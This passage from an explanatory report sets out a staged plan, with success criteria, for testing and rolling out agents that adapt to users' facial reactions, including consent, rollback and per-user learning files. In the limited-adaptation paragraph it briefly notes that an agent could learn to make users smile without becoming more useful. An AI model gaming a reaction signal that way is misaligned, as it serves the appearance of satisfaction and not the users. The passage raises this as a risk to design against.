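| Offline test | Engineers test the mapping on recordings of new people in new homes | At least 65% accuracy across 200 people, at least 60% in every major group of users, and better results than a model that sees only the context |
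| Silent logging | With users' consent, the product records the mapping's predictions but doesn't act on them | Accuracy within 5 points of the offline result, based on 1,000 answers from users |
| Questions only | A likely bad reaction prompts a question | The questions uncover a problem at least twice as often as questions at random moments |
| Rollback drill | Engineers practise undoing what the agent has learned | They can restore the previous version and any user's previous settings within a day |
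| Limited adaptation | The agent changes small, reversible habits for one user at a time | A week later, users rate its choices higher than a control group rates those of an agent that doesn't adapt, and no major group of users is worse off |

The comparison with a context-only model matters because an agent can often infer from context that something went wrong. For example, a robot vacuum that has just hit a chair can infer without a camera that its owner is probably annoyed. If faces add nothing to what the agent already knows, the company has no good reason to record them.

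During silent logging, the product has to find out what users really thought. It should sometimes ask them after moments when the mapping detected nothing, because otherwise the company can't count the problems the mapping missed. Short questions on the spot would probably work better than a later survey. Stiber and colleagues emailed a survey to the coffee robot's users and got few replies, even after reminders. With 1,000 answers from different people, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points, but it would be larger if a few enthusiastic users gave most of the answers.

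In the limited adaptation stage, a vacuum might change the order in which it cleans rooms, but it would still stay out of any room its owner has closed off. Designers should also cap how much reactions count relative to the task itself. In the simulated robot-arm experiment by Kim and colleagues, giving replayed brain signals too much weight made the arm less successful. Users' ratings a week later are a better test than smiles, because an agent could learn to make users smile without becoming more useful.

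The rollback drill comes before adaptation because some harm may become visible only after the agent has changed. If ratings in any major group fall below the control group's, the company should restore the old behaviour before looking for the cause. It will also need to undo what the agent learned from users who withdraw their consent. This is much easier if the agent keeps what it has learned about each person in a separate file, like PAHF's notes, than if the company has trained one shared network on everyone's reactions.
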